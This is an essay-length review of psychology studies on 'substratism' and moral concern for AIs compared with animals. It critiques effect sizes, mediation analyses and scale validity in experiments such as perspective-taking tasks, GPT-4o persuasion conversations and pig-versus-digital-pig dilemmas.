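An AI rated 30 for agency and 10 for experience, which is fairly typical, would get a moral standing of about 27.5, compared with about 40.7 for a non-AI with the same perceived mind. This 13-point gap is what one would expect if people gave AIs less weight for being AIs, beyond the effect of their beliefs about what AIs can feel. The gap shrinks as perceived mind increases and would vanish at about 84 on both dimensions, but this is an extrapolation, because no AI was rated close to that.

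The gap is an imperfect measure of substratism because most non-AIs with so little perceived mind were objects, and the river's high moral standing raises the group's average. It would be fairer to compare an AI with an animal that participants thought felt equally little, but the study included no such animal.

The formulas also seem to show that perceived experience matters more for AIs (.52) than for other entities (.43), but the model with AIs alone gives .43 for them too. This weakens the evidence for the researchers' suggestion that experience, which AIs seem to lack, may be especially important for giving them moral standing. The evidence that agency matters more for AIs is a little stronger, with figures of .20 or .25 for AIs and .13 for other entities. This fits the conjoint experiment, in which autonomy and moral judgement both increased concern.

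### The same predictor for animals?

Moral concern rises with perceived experience at a similar rate for AIs and other entities. The comparison group mixed animals with humans, objects and a river, so the study doesn't give an exact rate for animals. Still, there is no sign that people apply a wholly different standard to AIs when they think about pain and pleasure.

Perceived minds don't fully explain concern for animals either. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reviews evidence that people give humans greater moral protection than animals even when those humans cannot suffer, and concludes that membership of the human species probably matters to people in itself. The 13-point gap for AIs could reflect the same kind of preference, applied to another group of outsiders. It could equally reflect a separate preference for living or natural things, which would favor both the river and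 the pig over AIs.

Almost everyone grants that a pig can feel pain, so attitudes to pigs depend largely on how much people think that pain matters. Attitudes to ChatGPT depend first on whether people think it can feel pain at all, and most people attribute almost no experience to it.

Data from the 26-entity study could show whether concern for animals and concern for AIs are nonetheless linked. Each participant saw 13 of the entities. Only 12 of the 26 were not AIs, so everyone rated at least one AI, and about 98% would have rated at least one of the five animals. Researchers could therefore correlate the two kinds of concern in more than 950 people, adjusting for which entities each person saw. They could then check how much of the correlation remained among people who attributed the same amount of experience to the AIs.

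## Experiments that tried to raise concern for animals and AIs, 2023–2025

Even a strong correlation between concern for animals and concern for AIs does not show what produces it. Experiments can help explain it because researchers assign treatments at random. Suppose half of the participants watch a film about pig farming and the other half watch one about canal boats, then everyone rates both pigs and robots. Because of the random assignment, the two halves were on average equally kind, liberal and ready to see minds in things before the films. If the people who saw the pig film now rate robots higher, the film must have caused the difference, and something must connect the two attitudes.

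Carry-over of this kind would be the most direct experimental evidence that concern for animals and concern for AIs share a basis. Finding that the same technique raises concern for pigs in one group and for AIs in another is weaker evidence, because one technique can affect two attitudes that have different causes, just as aspirin relieves both headaches and sprained ankles.

If raising concern for one group did not raise concern for the other, that would also be weak evidence that the two attitudes have different causes, because the result depends on what the treatment changes. A film that persuades people that all suffering matters should also raise concern for robots, at least among viewers who think robots could suffer. But a film that only teaches people how clever pigs are gives them no reason to reconsider robots, even if the two attitudes share a cause.

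### Imagining the life of a pig or a digital human

Ladak and colleagues used the same technique on both targets in their perspective-taking experiments. In one, 271 people read about a farmed pig's life in a crowded shed, the physical and psychological harm this did to it, and its slaughter. The 273 people in the other read the story of the digital factory worker, which also described its unpleasant working conditions and the toll they took on its mind. The researchers randomly divided the participants in each experiment into three groups of about 90:

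- The perspective-taking group had to imagine how the pig or digital human felt about its situation.
- The stay-objective group had to remain detached and not get caught up in those feelings.
- The neutral group had no special instructions.

Most studies of perspective taking have no neutral group, so their results may only show that trying to be detached suppresses empathy. An earlier meta-analysis by McAuliffe and colleagues found that this was largely true for human targets. Ladak and colleagues expected a different result for pigs and AIs, since people usually feel little empathy for them and so have more room to increase it.

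The researchers measured moral concern, scores on the Speciesism and Substratism Scales, and two feelings that might explain any change: empathic concern and closeness. Empathic concern was the average rating of six emotions, such as compassion and tenderness. To measure closeness, which the paper calls "self-other overlap", participants chose from pairs of circles with increasing degrees of overlap. All the scores in the table run from 1 to 7.

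| Average score | Perspective taking | Neutral | Stay objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral concern for farmed pigs | 5.12 | 4.72 | 4.93 |
| Speciesism | 2.98 | 3.27 | 2.86 |
| Moral concern for digital humans | 3.95 | 4.05 | 4.04 |
| Substratism | 3.96 | 4.14 | 4.16 |
| Empathic concern for the pig | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.03 |
| Empathic concern for the digital human | 4.16 | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Closeness to the pig | 3.86 | 3.35 | 2.93 |
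| Closeness to the digital human | 3.13 | 3.05 | 2.62 |

Perspective taking had no significant overall effect on any of the moral attitudes. For pigs, the result is closer to inconclusive than negative. Moral concern was 0.40 points higher with perspective taking than in the neutral group (p = .082), and if that were the true effect, an experiment of this size would detect it only about 40% of the time. For digital humans, moral concern was 0.10 points lower with perspective taking, with a 95% interval for the difference from about −0.64 to 0.44. This interval overlaps a lot with the one for pigs, so the experiments don't show that perspective taking works better for pigs.

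The instructions themselves had less effect in the AI experiment. On a five-point scale, they raised participants' focus on the pig's feelings from 3.44 to 4.17, but raised focus on the digital human's feelings only from 3.40 to 3.80. Participants also found the digital human's story much less believable (2.51 out of 5, against 4.32 for the pig's). Ladak and colleagues speculate that perspective taking helps most with moderately distant beings. People empathise with those close to them without being asked, while a digital human may be so remote that asking has little effect.

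### Similar indirect effects

Ladak and colleagues did find indirect effects through empathic concern and closeness. They calculated each one by multiplying how much the instructions changed the feeling by how strongly the feeling was associated with the moral attitude when the instructions and the other feeling were held fixed. The table compares perspective taking with staying objective, with 95% intervals in brackets. The paper's signs are reversed where necessary so that a positive number always means a more favourable attitude.

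| Attitude | Through empathic concern | Through closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Moral concern for farmed pigs | .09 (.04 to .15) | .07 (.03 to .13) |
| Moral concern for digital humans | .07 (.01 to .14) | .05 (.003 to .09) |
| Lower speciesism | .04 (.01 to .09) | .07 (.02 to .13) |
| Lower substratism | .04 (.01 to .09) | .05 (.003 to .10) |

The corresponding coefficients for pigs and digital humans are close but imprecise. The effect through empathic concern differs by .02 between the two, with an interval from about −.06 to .10, so the true effects could be identical, or the one for pigs could be several times larger. The effects on concern were smaller when measured against the neutral group (.05 and .04 for pigs, .03 and .01 for digital humans), and none was significant.

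Even identical coefficients would not suggest that speciesism and substratism share a distinctive basis. Earlier experiments had found that perspective taking improves attitudes to older people, ethnic groups and the environment. If empathy makes people care more about almost anything, it will also make them care more about pigs and digital humans, whatever caused their original lack of concern.

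The indirect effects are also hard to interpret because only the instructions were randomized, not how much compassion people felt. People who already cared about digital humans probably felt more compassion when they read about one suffering. The instructions could then have raised compassion without changing anyone's moral views, and the multiplication would still give a positive indirect effect. Because the overall effect would be zero, the analysis would also show a "direct" effect of about the same size in the opposite direction.

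The results for digital humans are similar. The two indirect effects (.07 and .05) favour perspective taking and the direct effect (−.14) favours staying objective, so the total is close to zero. Ladak and colleagues prefer another explanation, in which staying objective has a real benefit. They suggest that people who have rarely thought about these beings may reason more carefully when detached, and conclude that neither species nor substrate matters morally.

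A shared moral principle would then explain the results. But someone who had concluded that substrate is irrelevant should score lower on substratism, and the direct effect of staying objective on substratism was close to zero (−.02, p = .70). The direct effect on speciesism was −.16 (p = .021), so the explanation fits the pig experiment better. The researchers advise caution about reading the indirect effects as causal. When they added personal distress to the analysis, the effects through empathic concern on both speciesism and substratism were no longer significant.

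The experiments also partly test whether concern for one kind of being carries over to others. When Ladak and colleagues controlled for general moral concern in the pig experiment, the indirect effects shrank by about a third, so part of the change seems to have been a broader rise in concern. The same control made no material difference in the AI experiment, where the general measure included farmed pigs and dogs, so feeling for the digital human doesn't seem to have spread to other beings. However, pigs were only one of six groups in that average, which also included rocks and family members. The data are public, so someone could compare the pig ratings alone across the three experimental groups. The pig experiment can't show whether concern for pigs spread to AIs, because its participants didn't rate any AI.

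### Four rounds with GPT-4o

Carter Allen and Lucius Caviola used argument instead of imagination in a study published online in July 2024. They recruited 400 US adults who resembled the population in age, gender and politics, and excluded three for incomplete data. Participants read that chimpanzees and digital humans have the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as ordinary humans. They then compared each with a typical human, on scales from 0 to 100, for intelligence, capacity for suffering and how bad it would be to harm it.

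A computer assigned each participant to discuss either a chimpanzee or a digital human. Participants wrote down why they had rated the harm as they did, then had four exchanges with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Allen and Caviola had instructed the model to argue that harming the assigned being is as bad as harming a typical human. Afterwards, participants saw all their earlier answers and could change them.

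The table shows each group's ratings of the target it discussed. Cohen's d is the effect size in standard deviations. The last column, calculated from the averages, shows how much of the distance to 100 the ratings covered.

| Rating | Before | After | d | Share of distance to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harming a chimpanzee | 83.9 | 87.6 | .36 | 23% |
| Harming a digital human | 44.4 | 56.9 | .59 | 22% |
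| Chimpanzee's capacity to suffer | 87.3 | 90.0 | .21 | 21% |
| Digital human's capacity to suffer | 53.7 | 63.7 | .48 | 22% |
| Chimpanzee's intelligence | 57.2 | 64.5 | .37 | 17% |
| Digital human's intelligence | 76.6 | 80.3 | .30 | 16% |

Concern for digital humans rose by 12.5 points and concern for chimpanzees by 3.7. This difference may not mean that people are more open-minded about digital beings because, as Allen and Caviola warn, the chimpanzee ratings may have had little room to rise. The last column supports this explanation, since the conversations raised both ratings by almost the same share of the room available.

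This parallel may have arisen because participants knew which view the model was arguing for, and then saw their old answers with an invitation to revise them. Some probably moved their sliders out of politeness or because they thought the researchers expected it. Allen and Caviola think this accounts for some or much of the effect, and planned to question the same people again about a month later to see whether the effect lasted. Participants rated the model 6.43 out of 7 for respectfulness, and those who found it more respectful changed their answers more.

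The standard deviation of the harm ratings fell from 21.6 to 19.6 for chimpanzees but rose from 36.1 to 39.0 for digital humans. Participants' ratings of digital humans spread further apart, presumably because the arguments persuaded some people a lot and others hardly at all.

This study could have tested carry-over in both directions, because everyone rated both targets before and after the conversation. Allen and Caviola used ratings of the target people hadn't discussed as the comparison, and the published results don't include them. To calculate the effect on concern for chimpanzees, for example, they took the change in chimpanzee ratings among people who had discussed chimpanzees and subtracted the change among people who had discussed digital humans. If a conversation about one target had also raised concern for the other, the effect sizes in the table would be smaller, but readers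 couldn't tell that carry-over was the reason.

The raw data are public, but a rise in the other rating would be hard to interpret. Arguing with a fluent chatbot about chimpanzees may make digital minds seem more plausible, whether or not it changes people's views on chimpanzees. To rule this out, a study would need an additional group that talks to the chatbot about an unrelated topic, such as gardening.

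### Doubt about sentience or bias about substrate

Allen and Caviola think people care little about digital humans mainly because they doubt that digital minds can be sentient, and less because of "pure substratism", a bare preference for biological beings. They find this hopeful because a factual belief may change as evidence accumulates, while pure substratism might be as hard to change as speciesism.

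In their regression covering both targets, each extra point of perceived capacity to suffer went with .65 more points on the harm scale, and each extra point of perceived intelligence with .12. Because a typical human counts as 100 on every scale, these slopes give a rough estimate of how much of the shortfall in concern the two beliefs account for.

| | Chimpanzee | Digital human |
|---|---|---|
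| Shortfall in how bad harm is | 16.1 | 55.6 |
| Part that goes with doubts about suffering | 8.3 | 30.1 |
| Part that goes with doubts about intelligence | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| Remainder | 2.7 | 22.7 |

Doubt about suffering accounts for just over half of the shortfall for digital humans, so "mainly" is fair. But it leaves a large remainder of 23 points, while the remainder for chimpanzees is close to zero. Part of the remainder for digital humans may be substratism, and part may come from other beliefs, such as that an engineer could restore a damaged simulation from a backup. If the suffering scale measured people's beliefs noisily, the slope of .65 is too low and the true remainder is smaller.

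The tiny remainder for chimpanzees is suspicious because participants in *Humans first* strongly favoured humans over animals of equal mental capacity. A slider lets people say that harming a chimpanzee is nearly as bad as harming a human without having to choose between them, so it may understate bias against both chimpanzees and digital humans. In later dilemmas that O'Toole describes, people preferred protecting one biological human over about 1,000 digital ones.

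Allen and Caviola also tested whether changes in perceived suffering explained the changes in concern. They report an indirect effect of 5.92 points for chimpanzees and 0.60 for digital humans, but the labels look swapped. An effect of 5.92 is larger than the 3.7-point rise in concern for chimpanzees, whose perceived suffering rose by only 2.7 points. For digital humans, 0.60 would be about 5% of the 12.5-point rise in concern, which would undermine the study's main conclusion. If 5.92 is the effect for digital humans, changed beliefs about suffering would explain a little under half of that rise.

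It is harder to tell why participants doubted that digital humans could suffer. They had read that digital humans would suffer exactly as biological humans do, yet on average they rated this capacity at 54 out of 100. Someone who has thought about it and believes no computation can produce feelings may give the same rating as someone who rejects the idea simply because a digital human isn't alive.

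In *Anti Robot Speciesism*, denying robots human-like attributes also helped people avoid discomfort about using them for unsavoury tasks. Meat eaters similarly play down the minds of farm animals. Allen and Caviola's participants had no digital humans working for them, so this motive was probably weak, but it could grow if such beings became profitable. Caviola, Sebo and Birch (2025), in *What will society think about AI consciousness?*, draw on the animal case and include economic factors among those that shape whether people see AIs as conscious.

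In *Lucius Caviola*, a later PRISM interview about the future of digital minds, Caviola discusses how "biological chauvinism" leads people to deny consciousness even to perfect copies of human brains. If that is right, part of what the 2024 study counted as doubt about sentience is bias about what a mind is made of.

*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports five experiments in which 3,455 participants imagined future AIs that looked and behaved exactly like humans. On average, participants thought these AIs would be about as conscious as an ant. They gave higher ratings when experts said the AI was conscious, as they should if their doubts were honest doubts about the facts. But they also gave higher ratings when they had formed an emotional connection with the AI or when it had a physical body, and neither is obviously good evidence of consciousness.

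The largest increase came when the AI had gradually developed out of a human and kept that person's memories and other psychological traits. A simple bias against silicon does not easily explain this, since the result is still an AI. Perhaps people give more weight to whether someone they recognise as a person is still there than to what the machine is made of.

### Making an AI sentient by description

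If doubt about sentience reduces concern, removing the doubt should increase it. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, using a fictional office assistant called Corion. In one of their experiments, 256 US adults read either that Corion has no senses or moods, or that it has a rich emotional life. In the sentient version, a cool breeze gives Corion intense pleasure and leaves it content long afterwards.

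The description had a large effect on how sentient people thought Corion was. Average ratings were 6 out of 100 in one group and 69 in the other, a difference of 2.91 standard deviations. The effect on moral consideration for robots and AIs in general was much smaller. The groups differed by .26 standard deviations on whether fairness applies to robots and AIs (p = .036) and by .24 on how people should treat them, which just missed significance (p = .054).

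The contrast is weaker evidence against Allen and Caviola than it looks, because participants rated Corion's sentience but were asked about the moral treatment of AIs in general. Someone can accept that Corion feels pleasure, care about Corion and still think that the chatbot on her phone feels nothing. For a direct test, Pauketat and colleagues would have had to ask how wrong it is to harm Corion.

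A companion experiment with 254 people described Corion as either autonomous or not, without saying whether it could feel. The autonomous version raised perceived sentience by about 30 points, half as much as the sentient version did, but its effect on the treatment of AIs was .44, compared with .24 for the sentient version. That difference could be due to chance, and sentience had the stronger effect on moral consideration across all four of the paper's experiments. Still, concern for AIs in general doesn't seem to follow perceived sentience very closely.

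Participants who read about a sentient Corion also saw AIs as more harmful (.32) and were more supportive of banning advanced AI (.30). Telling people that a pig has feelings presumably doesn't make them afraid of pigs, so an argument for sentience might raise concern for an animal more straightforwardly than for an AI, even if people apply the same moral principle to both.

PRISM also mentions economic games in which people refused to harm an AI that they explicitly believed was not conscious. For those people, doubt about sentience can't be what decides how they treat the AI.

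### From real dogs to robot dogs

In *Moral Spillover in Human-AI Interaction*, Manoli and Pauketat (2023) use "moral spillover" to mean any transfer of moral attitudes or behaviours from one setting to another. The transfer can be between two behaviours, as when someone who saves water starts to save electricity, between two points in time, or between two kinds of being. This last type, contextual spillover, could connect attitudes towards animals with attitudes towards AIs. It can also be negative, as when someone who dislikes one robot comes to dislike all robots.

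Manoli and Pauketat's main example involving animals and AIs is a 2016 study by Nadia Chernyak and Heather Gary. In the study, children aged five and seven who had a dog at home treated a robot dog better than children who didn't. The obvious interpretation is that caring for a real dog teaches children kindness, which they extend to dog-like things.

Dog ownership was not randomly assigned, though. Families that choose to keep a dog may already be warmer towards animals, and may teach their children to be gentle with everything. Children with a dog may also be better at reading a wagging tail, which would make the robot more appealing without changing their moral outlook. The robot's behaviour mattered as well. *Autonomous Movement Predicts Children's Moral Regard and Prosocial Behavior* (Chernyak and Gary, 2014) had already linked children's treatment of a robot dog to whether it moved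 by itself.

The example is also about as favourable to spillover as possible, because the robot is a copy of the animal. Manoli and Pauketat point out that concern for a dog might spread to a robot dog but not to a language model without a body. A child who is kind to a robot dog may be responding to its resemblance to a dog, in which case the result is weak evidence about concern for AIs in general.

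Two other studies of children and robot animals get cited in this area, but they answer different questions. The Psychologist describes how Gail Melson and colleagues filmed 72 children, aged 7 to 15, playing for 45 minutes with an Australian Shepherd and 45 minutes with Aibo, Sony's robot dog. They asked the children questions such as whether each dog could feel happy and whether it was all right to hit it. The study compared attitudes to the two dogs, with mixed results, but it doesn't show that one attitude influenced the other.

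*Influence of Animallike Affective Non-verbal Behavior on Children's Perceptions* tested a robot animal that might one day teach children not to be cruel to real ones, which would be spillover from machines to animals. Children attributed more mental abilities to the robot when it expressed emotions as an animal would. Those who saw it as more sociable were less accepting of cruelty towards it, but those who attributed more mental abilities to it generally were not. If attributing more mental abilities to the robot doesn't reliably make children less accepting of cruelty even towards the robot, it is unclear how it would make them less cruel to live animals.

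More recent experiments are about spillover among AIs. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) tested whether a single chatbot's immoral act changes attitudes to chatbots in general, compared with the same act by a human assistant. It had no animal condition. In January 2026, Pauketat listed spillover in interactions with robots in Japan among the Sentience Institute's projects, but gave no results.

A proper test of spillover between animals and AIs would need far more people than any of the perspective-taking groups had. Suppose a film raised concern for pigs by .40 standard deviations and a quarter of this effect carried over to AIs. Concern for AIs would then rise by .10 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 1,570 people to watch the pig film and another 1,570 to watch the control film about canal boats to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect.

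## A validated scale for bias against AI, 2025–2026

In *Anti Robot Speciesism*, marketing researchers Julian De Freitas, Noah Castelo, Bernd Schmitt and Miklos Sarvary studied how people would react to robots that nobody could tell apart from humans. Since no such robots exist, they mostly showed participants a picture of a person and told some of them that it was a robot. The face and clothes stayed the same, so any difference in the answers had to come from the label.

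The table gives average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, for four of the six experiments. Except in the health shop experiment, the participant numbers include people who saw a third version, such as a picture of an actual robot.

| Setting | Rating | Called a human | Called a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (204 participants) | Comfort with interacting | 7.01 | 5.67 |
| Pharmacy (301) | Comfort with shopping there | 9.11 | 5.35 |
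| | Consciousness and a soul | 8.60 | 1.68 |
| Health shop (201) | Being alive and biological | 7.62 | 0.95 |
| | Consciousness, a soul, empathy and experiencing meaning | 7.01 | 1.72 |
| | Overall view of the service | 6.83 | 5.27 |
| Shop (610) | Overall view of the service | 6.44 | 5.67 |

Participants attributed almost no inner life to the robots, but the effect on how they felt about shopping was much smaller. They rated the human in the health shop only 7.62 for being alive, so some may have answered carelessly or suspected a trick.

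De Freitas and colleagues argue that people denied the robots these qualities because the robots weren't biological. In the health shop experiment, participants who saw the employee as less of a living organism also thought she had less consciousness and empathy, and participants who thought she had less of these qualities expected worse service. But the researchers only measured these beliefs and didn't vary them separately, so the causal order could be different.

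It is also unclear how much of the denial is bias. The description called the robots "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way", but the details covered only looks, movement, conversation and work. A participant could accept all of them and still think the robots feel nothing.

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) defends a philosophical version of that view. The paper argues that a conscious subject needs a boundary that it actively maintains through metabolism, and that an AI has none because it is continuous with its hardware and the power grid, so people can only draw the line around it arbitrarily. Someone who accepts this would rate a robot at 0 for consciousness without being a substratist, because they object to how the machine works and not to silicon as such. A machine that built and maintained itself as a living cell does might qualify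 as conscious.

### Changing the belief, and sending the robot down a mine

In another experiment, the researchers tried to change the belief directly by showing 200 people a video of a professor explaining either that robots could have conscious minds or that they couldn't. Belief in robot minds averaged 6.36 in the first group and 3.02 in the second. The first group also expected to feel more comfortable in a shop staffed by robots (5.11 against 3.88) and was more interested in a robot companion (3.50 against 1.87).

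A lecture on philosophy of mind shouldn't have made this much difference if people simply disliked non-biological beings. However, participants also had to write down why the professor was probably right, so some may have answered the later questions to match. When they chose which of two organisations should receive a $1 donation, 50% of the first group and 40% of the second picked the one in favour of human-like robots, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Comfort with robots is also different from moral concern for them, since someone can be happy to buy aspirin from a robot and see nothing wrong with scrapping it.

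Only the last experiment measured moral concern. Its 519 participants watched a video of a robot introducing itself and read that the robot was physically and mentally indistinguishable from a human. One group also read that such robots work in radioactive mines, where they die early. Another read that the robots slowly wear out and die.

| Average rating (0–100) | No further details | Wears out naturally | Dies from mine work |
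|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to understand harm to itself | 47.2 | 48.6 | 40.1 |
| Moral concern | 51.1 | 49.5 | 35.3 |

De Freitas and colleagues compare this with meat eaters who play down the minds of farm animals. Participants thought the miners understood harm less, but that explains less than half of the drop in moral concern. The indirect effect through perceived understanding was 4.2 points of the 15.8-point difference from the first group (about 26%) and 5.0 points of the 14.2-point difference from the second (about 35%).

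Something else must have lowered concern for the miners, perhaps the detail in the story that the mines were too dangerous for humans. A participant who said it was wrong to let the robot die might have felt that she was volunteering a person to take its place. The participants also gained nothing from the mine, whereas the meat eaters in Bastian and colleagues' experiment expected to eat meat shortly afterwards.

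### Speciesism with the animals taken out

None of the six experiments, as the main text describes them, measured attitudes to animals. The researchers borrowed the word "speciesism" and, in the experiment with 610 participants, adapted some items from the scale by Caviola, Everett and Faber. They replaced "animals" with "robots" to produce statements such as "Morally, robots will always count for less than humans", and turned the item on legal rights for chimpanzees into one about robots that have become indistinguishable from humans.

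Participants answered these items two days before the main survey. The 65% who scored above 4.4 rated the shop 1.27 points lower when its employee was a robot, while the rest rated it about the same either way. So, as one would expect, people who think robots count for less also like robot staff less. This doesn't show whether they also think pigs count for less.

In another condition, participants rated an employee they thought was human, then learned it was a robot and rated the shop again. This time, low scorers reacted about as badly as high scorers. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have felt deceived. If so, a bad rating for a robot can reflect annoyance with the shop rather than a view about robots' moral worth.

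In *Speciesism*, Schmitt (2020) borrowed the word "speciesism" for a bias that could keep even perfect robots out of shops and restaurants. In the 2025 paper, he and his co-authors explain that they don't consider robots a biological species. Their definition depends on a robot not being a member of *Homo sapiens*. But a human-like robot differs from a human in both species and material, so the experiments can't show which difference people were reacting to.

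Other marketing researchers moved even further from the original meaning of "speciesism". De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents*, had 214 people order fast food from a chatbot. Average trust in the company was 5.26 out of 7 when the chatbot never revealed that it was a chatbot, 5.25 when participants learned this before the conversation, and 3.82 when the chatbot mentioned it during the conversation. The drop was concentrated among people with high "speciesism" scores.

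De Cicco and colleagues adapted Caviola and colleagues' speciesism items, dropping those about owning beings or using them for one's own pleasure because they suited animals better. After discussions with 12 consumers, they added items about chatbots' shortcomings. De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues list the final nine items in *When Sales Agents Aren't Human*. One is "I do not think non-human agents are clever", and another says that the respondent prefers dealing with humans. None asks whether harming a chatbot would be wrong. The scale would therefore rate people as speciesist if they find chatbots irritating, regardless of their views on animals.

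Fiestas Lopez Guido, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Retail robots as sales assistants*, found that people high in speciesism thought less of robot shop assistants that weren't very intelligent, but not of intelligent ones. A Queensland University of Technology summary, *Retail Robots as Sales Assistants*, gives the sizes of the three experiments as 372, 119 and 396 participants. Neither the abstract nor the summary specifies whether the speciesism items were about animals or robots. If they were about animals, this would be rare evidence that attitudes to animals predict reactions to machines, though only reactions to the machines' competence. Cheng and Wang (2024), in *Influencer-product attractiveness transference in interactive fashion marketing*, avoid this ambiguity in their research on virtual influencers by using the phrase "speciesism against AI".

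Searches for studies of speciesism and AI therefore turn up several that appear to link the two but have no identifiable measure of attitudes to animals. Some of these examine what is better called "substratism", and the rest examine a preference for human staff.

### Eight items about AIs

In *Substratism*, Ali Ladak, Janet Pauketat, Jacy Reese Anthis, Steve Loughnan and Matti Wilks set out to measure bias against AI under the name "substratism". The article is assigned to the December 2026 issue of its journal, which O'Toole identifies as *Computers in Human Behavior*. This account relies on the public abstract, which reports five preregistered studies with 2,129 participants but no correlation coefficients.

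In the first study, the researchers cut a large pool of items down to eight and found that a single factor described the answers best. Choosing the best items from a large pool tends to make a scale look better than it is, because some items do well in one sample by chance. So the researchers tested the eight items on new people in the second and third studies, and found the single factor again. Pauketat and Anthis had no comparable validation for the six adapted items in their 2022 survey.

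A single factor shows that people answer the eight items consistently, but it doesn't show why they answer as they do. So it can't show how well the new scale separates substratism from doubt about sentience. Poor separation of the two was the old scale's main weakness.

In the second and third studies, substratism was also correlated with some beliefs and behaviours related to AI, such as seeing AI as a threat and interacting with it. Its correlations with other prejudices and their underlying causes were weak or absent.

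In Pauketat and Anthis's survey, fear for jobs and safety did not predict excluding AIs from fairness. This does not necessarily contradict the link with threat, because they added threat and substratism to their model at the same stage. If people who feel threatened by AIs are also more substratist, the substratism score could have accounted for most of what threat would otherwise have predicted.

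Both links support the hypothesis that speciesism and substratism have partly separate causes. Few people see pigs as a threat to their jobs, and most have no contact with pigs that closely resembles using an AI. But the correlations don't establish what causes what. Fear of AIs might make people less willing to care about them, or people who already look down on AIs might be quicker to believe alarming news about them.

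In the last two studies, people with higher substratism scores were more likely to put humans and animals before AIs in moral dilemmas and charitable donations. Scores also predicted whether people chose to learn about an AI rights charity and its petition. Many scales predict only answers to other questions, so the donations and the choice to read about the charity are useful evidence that this one also predicts behavior.

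The donation choices are still weak evidence about motives. Someone who thinks no existing AI can suffer has a good reason to give to a donkey sanctuary instead, no matter how she would treat an AI that could suffer. She may also be a committed antispeciesist. A choice between animals and AIs therefore may not show whether a donor cares little about AIs or a great deal about animals.

### One pig or a thousand digital pigs

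The physicist and science communicator Sabine Hossenfelder describes the dilemmas in more detail in *Substratism, Societal Collapse, & The Origin of Continents*, an issue of her newsletter. She writes that participants had to imagine a human or a pig whose mind, including its ability to feel pleasure and pain, had been copied perfectly into a computer. She reports that they would rather protect one living human than about 1,000 digital humans, and one living pig than 1,000 digital pigs.

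This is a secondary account. The figure for humans that O'Toole quotes comes from a post by Hossenfelder, so it isn't independent confirmation. She also doesn't explain how the researchers arrived at 1,000. It could be a typical answer or the largest number participants could choose. If it was the largest, many participants might have preferred one biological pig to any number of digital ones.

The pigs are more informative than the humans. The table shows what differs between the two beings in each kind of choice.

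| Choice | Is only one a member of the human species? | Is only one biological? |
|---|---|---|
| Human or pig | Yes | No |
| Human or human-like robot | Yes | Yes |
| Human or digital human | Arguably | Yes |
| Pig or digital pig | No | Yes |

If Hossenfelder's account is right, people gave weight to the difference between living and digital beings even when their own species wasn't involved. Loyalty to humans would give them no reason to prefer the biological pig to a digital one, let alone to sacrifice 1,000 digital pigs for it. Such loyalty might explain why someone chooses the biological human over the digital one, if she thinks a computer program can't belong to her species.

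The preference also shows that substratism is not a dislike of everything nonhuman. Most participants presumably ate pork, yet they sided with the pig. But the choice shows only which pig they preferred, not how much they cared about either, so a pig farmer and an animal rights campaigner could give the same answer.

A pig and its digital copy differ in more than material. People may assume that a deleted program can be restored from a backup, or that losing a copy matters less while the original is still alive. They may also doubt that 1,000 identical pigs are 1,000 separate lives. If the same people answered questions about humans before pigs, some may have repeated their answer to be consistent. A fairer test would describe digital pigs that have no living originals, differ from one another and can't be restored.

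A choice between a digital human and a biological pig would be even more revealing, because it would test whether species or material matters more to people. We would expect people who care mainly about human minds to protect the digital human, and those who care mainly about living bodies to protect the pig.

### What happens to generalised prejudice

The hypothesis of generalised prejudice predicted that substratism would correlate with racism, sexism and a preference for hierarchy, as speciesism does. Hossenfelder reports that racism and sexism, among other prejudices, had little or no relationship with substratism. The abstract's phrase "other prejudices and their underlying causes" suggests that the researchers also tested the kind of general tendencies the hypothesis relies on. The result agrees with the earlier survey, in which social dominance orientation correlated only weakly with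 substratism. Together, the two results make it unlikely that substratism is mainly a form of looking down on outgroups.

Speciesism correlated with both sexism and racism, even though people feel fairly free to put animals below humans. This weakens one defense of the hypothesis, that substratism's correlations with sexism and racism are low because people hide those prejudices in surveys but feel free to be rude about machines. According to the abstract, substratism also varies widely between people, so the low correlations are unlikely to result from nearly everyone scoring high on it. The best remaining defense is that "weakly correlated" covers a range of values, and a correlation of .20 would leave more room for a common cause than one of .05.

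The prejudice results don't show whether speciesism and substratism are related. The abstract doesn't list the prejudices, and Hossenfelder names only two, so neither source shows whether speciesism was among them. If speciesism and substratism are correlated, a general tendency to look down on outgroups probably explains only a small part of the correlation.

A shared moral principle could explain more, even if few people hold it. Suppose speciesism and substratism are unrelated among 95% of people. The other 5% believe that only sentience matters and accept that an AI could be sentient, so they score two standard deviations lower on both scales. The two scales would then correlate at about .16 across the whole population. If only 2% of people held the principle, the correlation would be about .07.

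Weak correlations with racism and sexism don't count against this explanation, because people who reason this way about animals and AI needn't have unusual views about race or gender. Researchers could test the explanation by excluding people who endorse the principle and checking whether the correlation disappears. They would need a large sample, since 5% of 400 people is only 20.

Doubt about sentience could also explain much of the preference for biological beings. Participants had to imagine that the digital copies felt as much pain as the originals, but they may not have believed it. Many of Allen and Caviola's participants seem to have doubted a similar description. Anyone who agrees with the argument about metabolism would reject the description.

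However, moderate doubt doesn't easily justify choosing one biological pig over 1,000 digital ones. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that digital pigs feel pain, and who wants to protect as many feeling beings as she can, should count 1,000 digital pigs as 500. Her doubt would justify choosing the biological pig only if she put the chance below one in 1,000.

But not everyone multiplies like this. If one digital pig can't feel, presumably none of them can, so choosing the 1,000 carries a 50% risk of protecting nobody. An extremely cautious person might choose the biological pig because she is sure it can suffer, without believing that silicon makes pain matter less.

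Researchers could tell these people apart by asking, right after each dilemma, how likely the digital pigs are to feel pain. Those who answer 100% and still choose the one biological pig come closest to showing substratism, provided they also accept that each copy is a separate life that no backup can restore. Adding the Speciesism Scale to the same survey would show whether these respondents also think animals always count for less.
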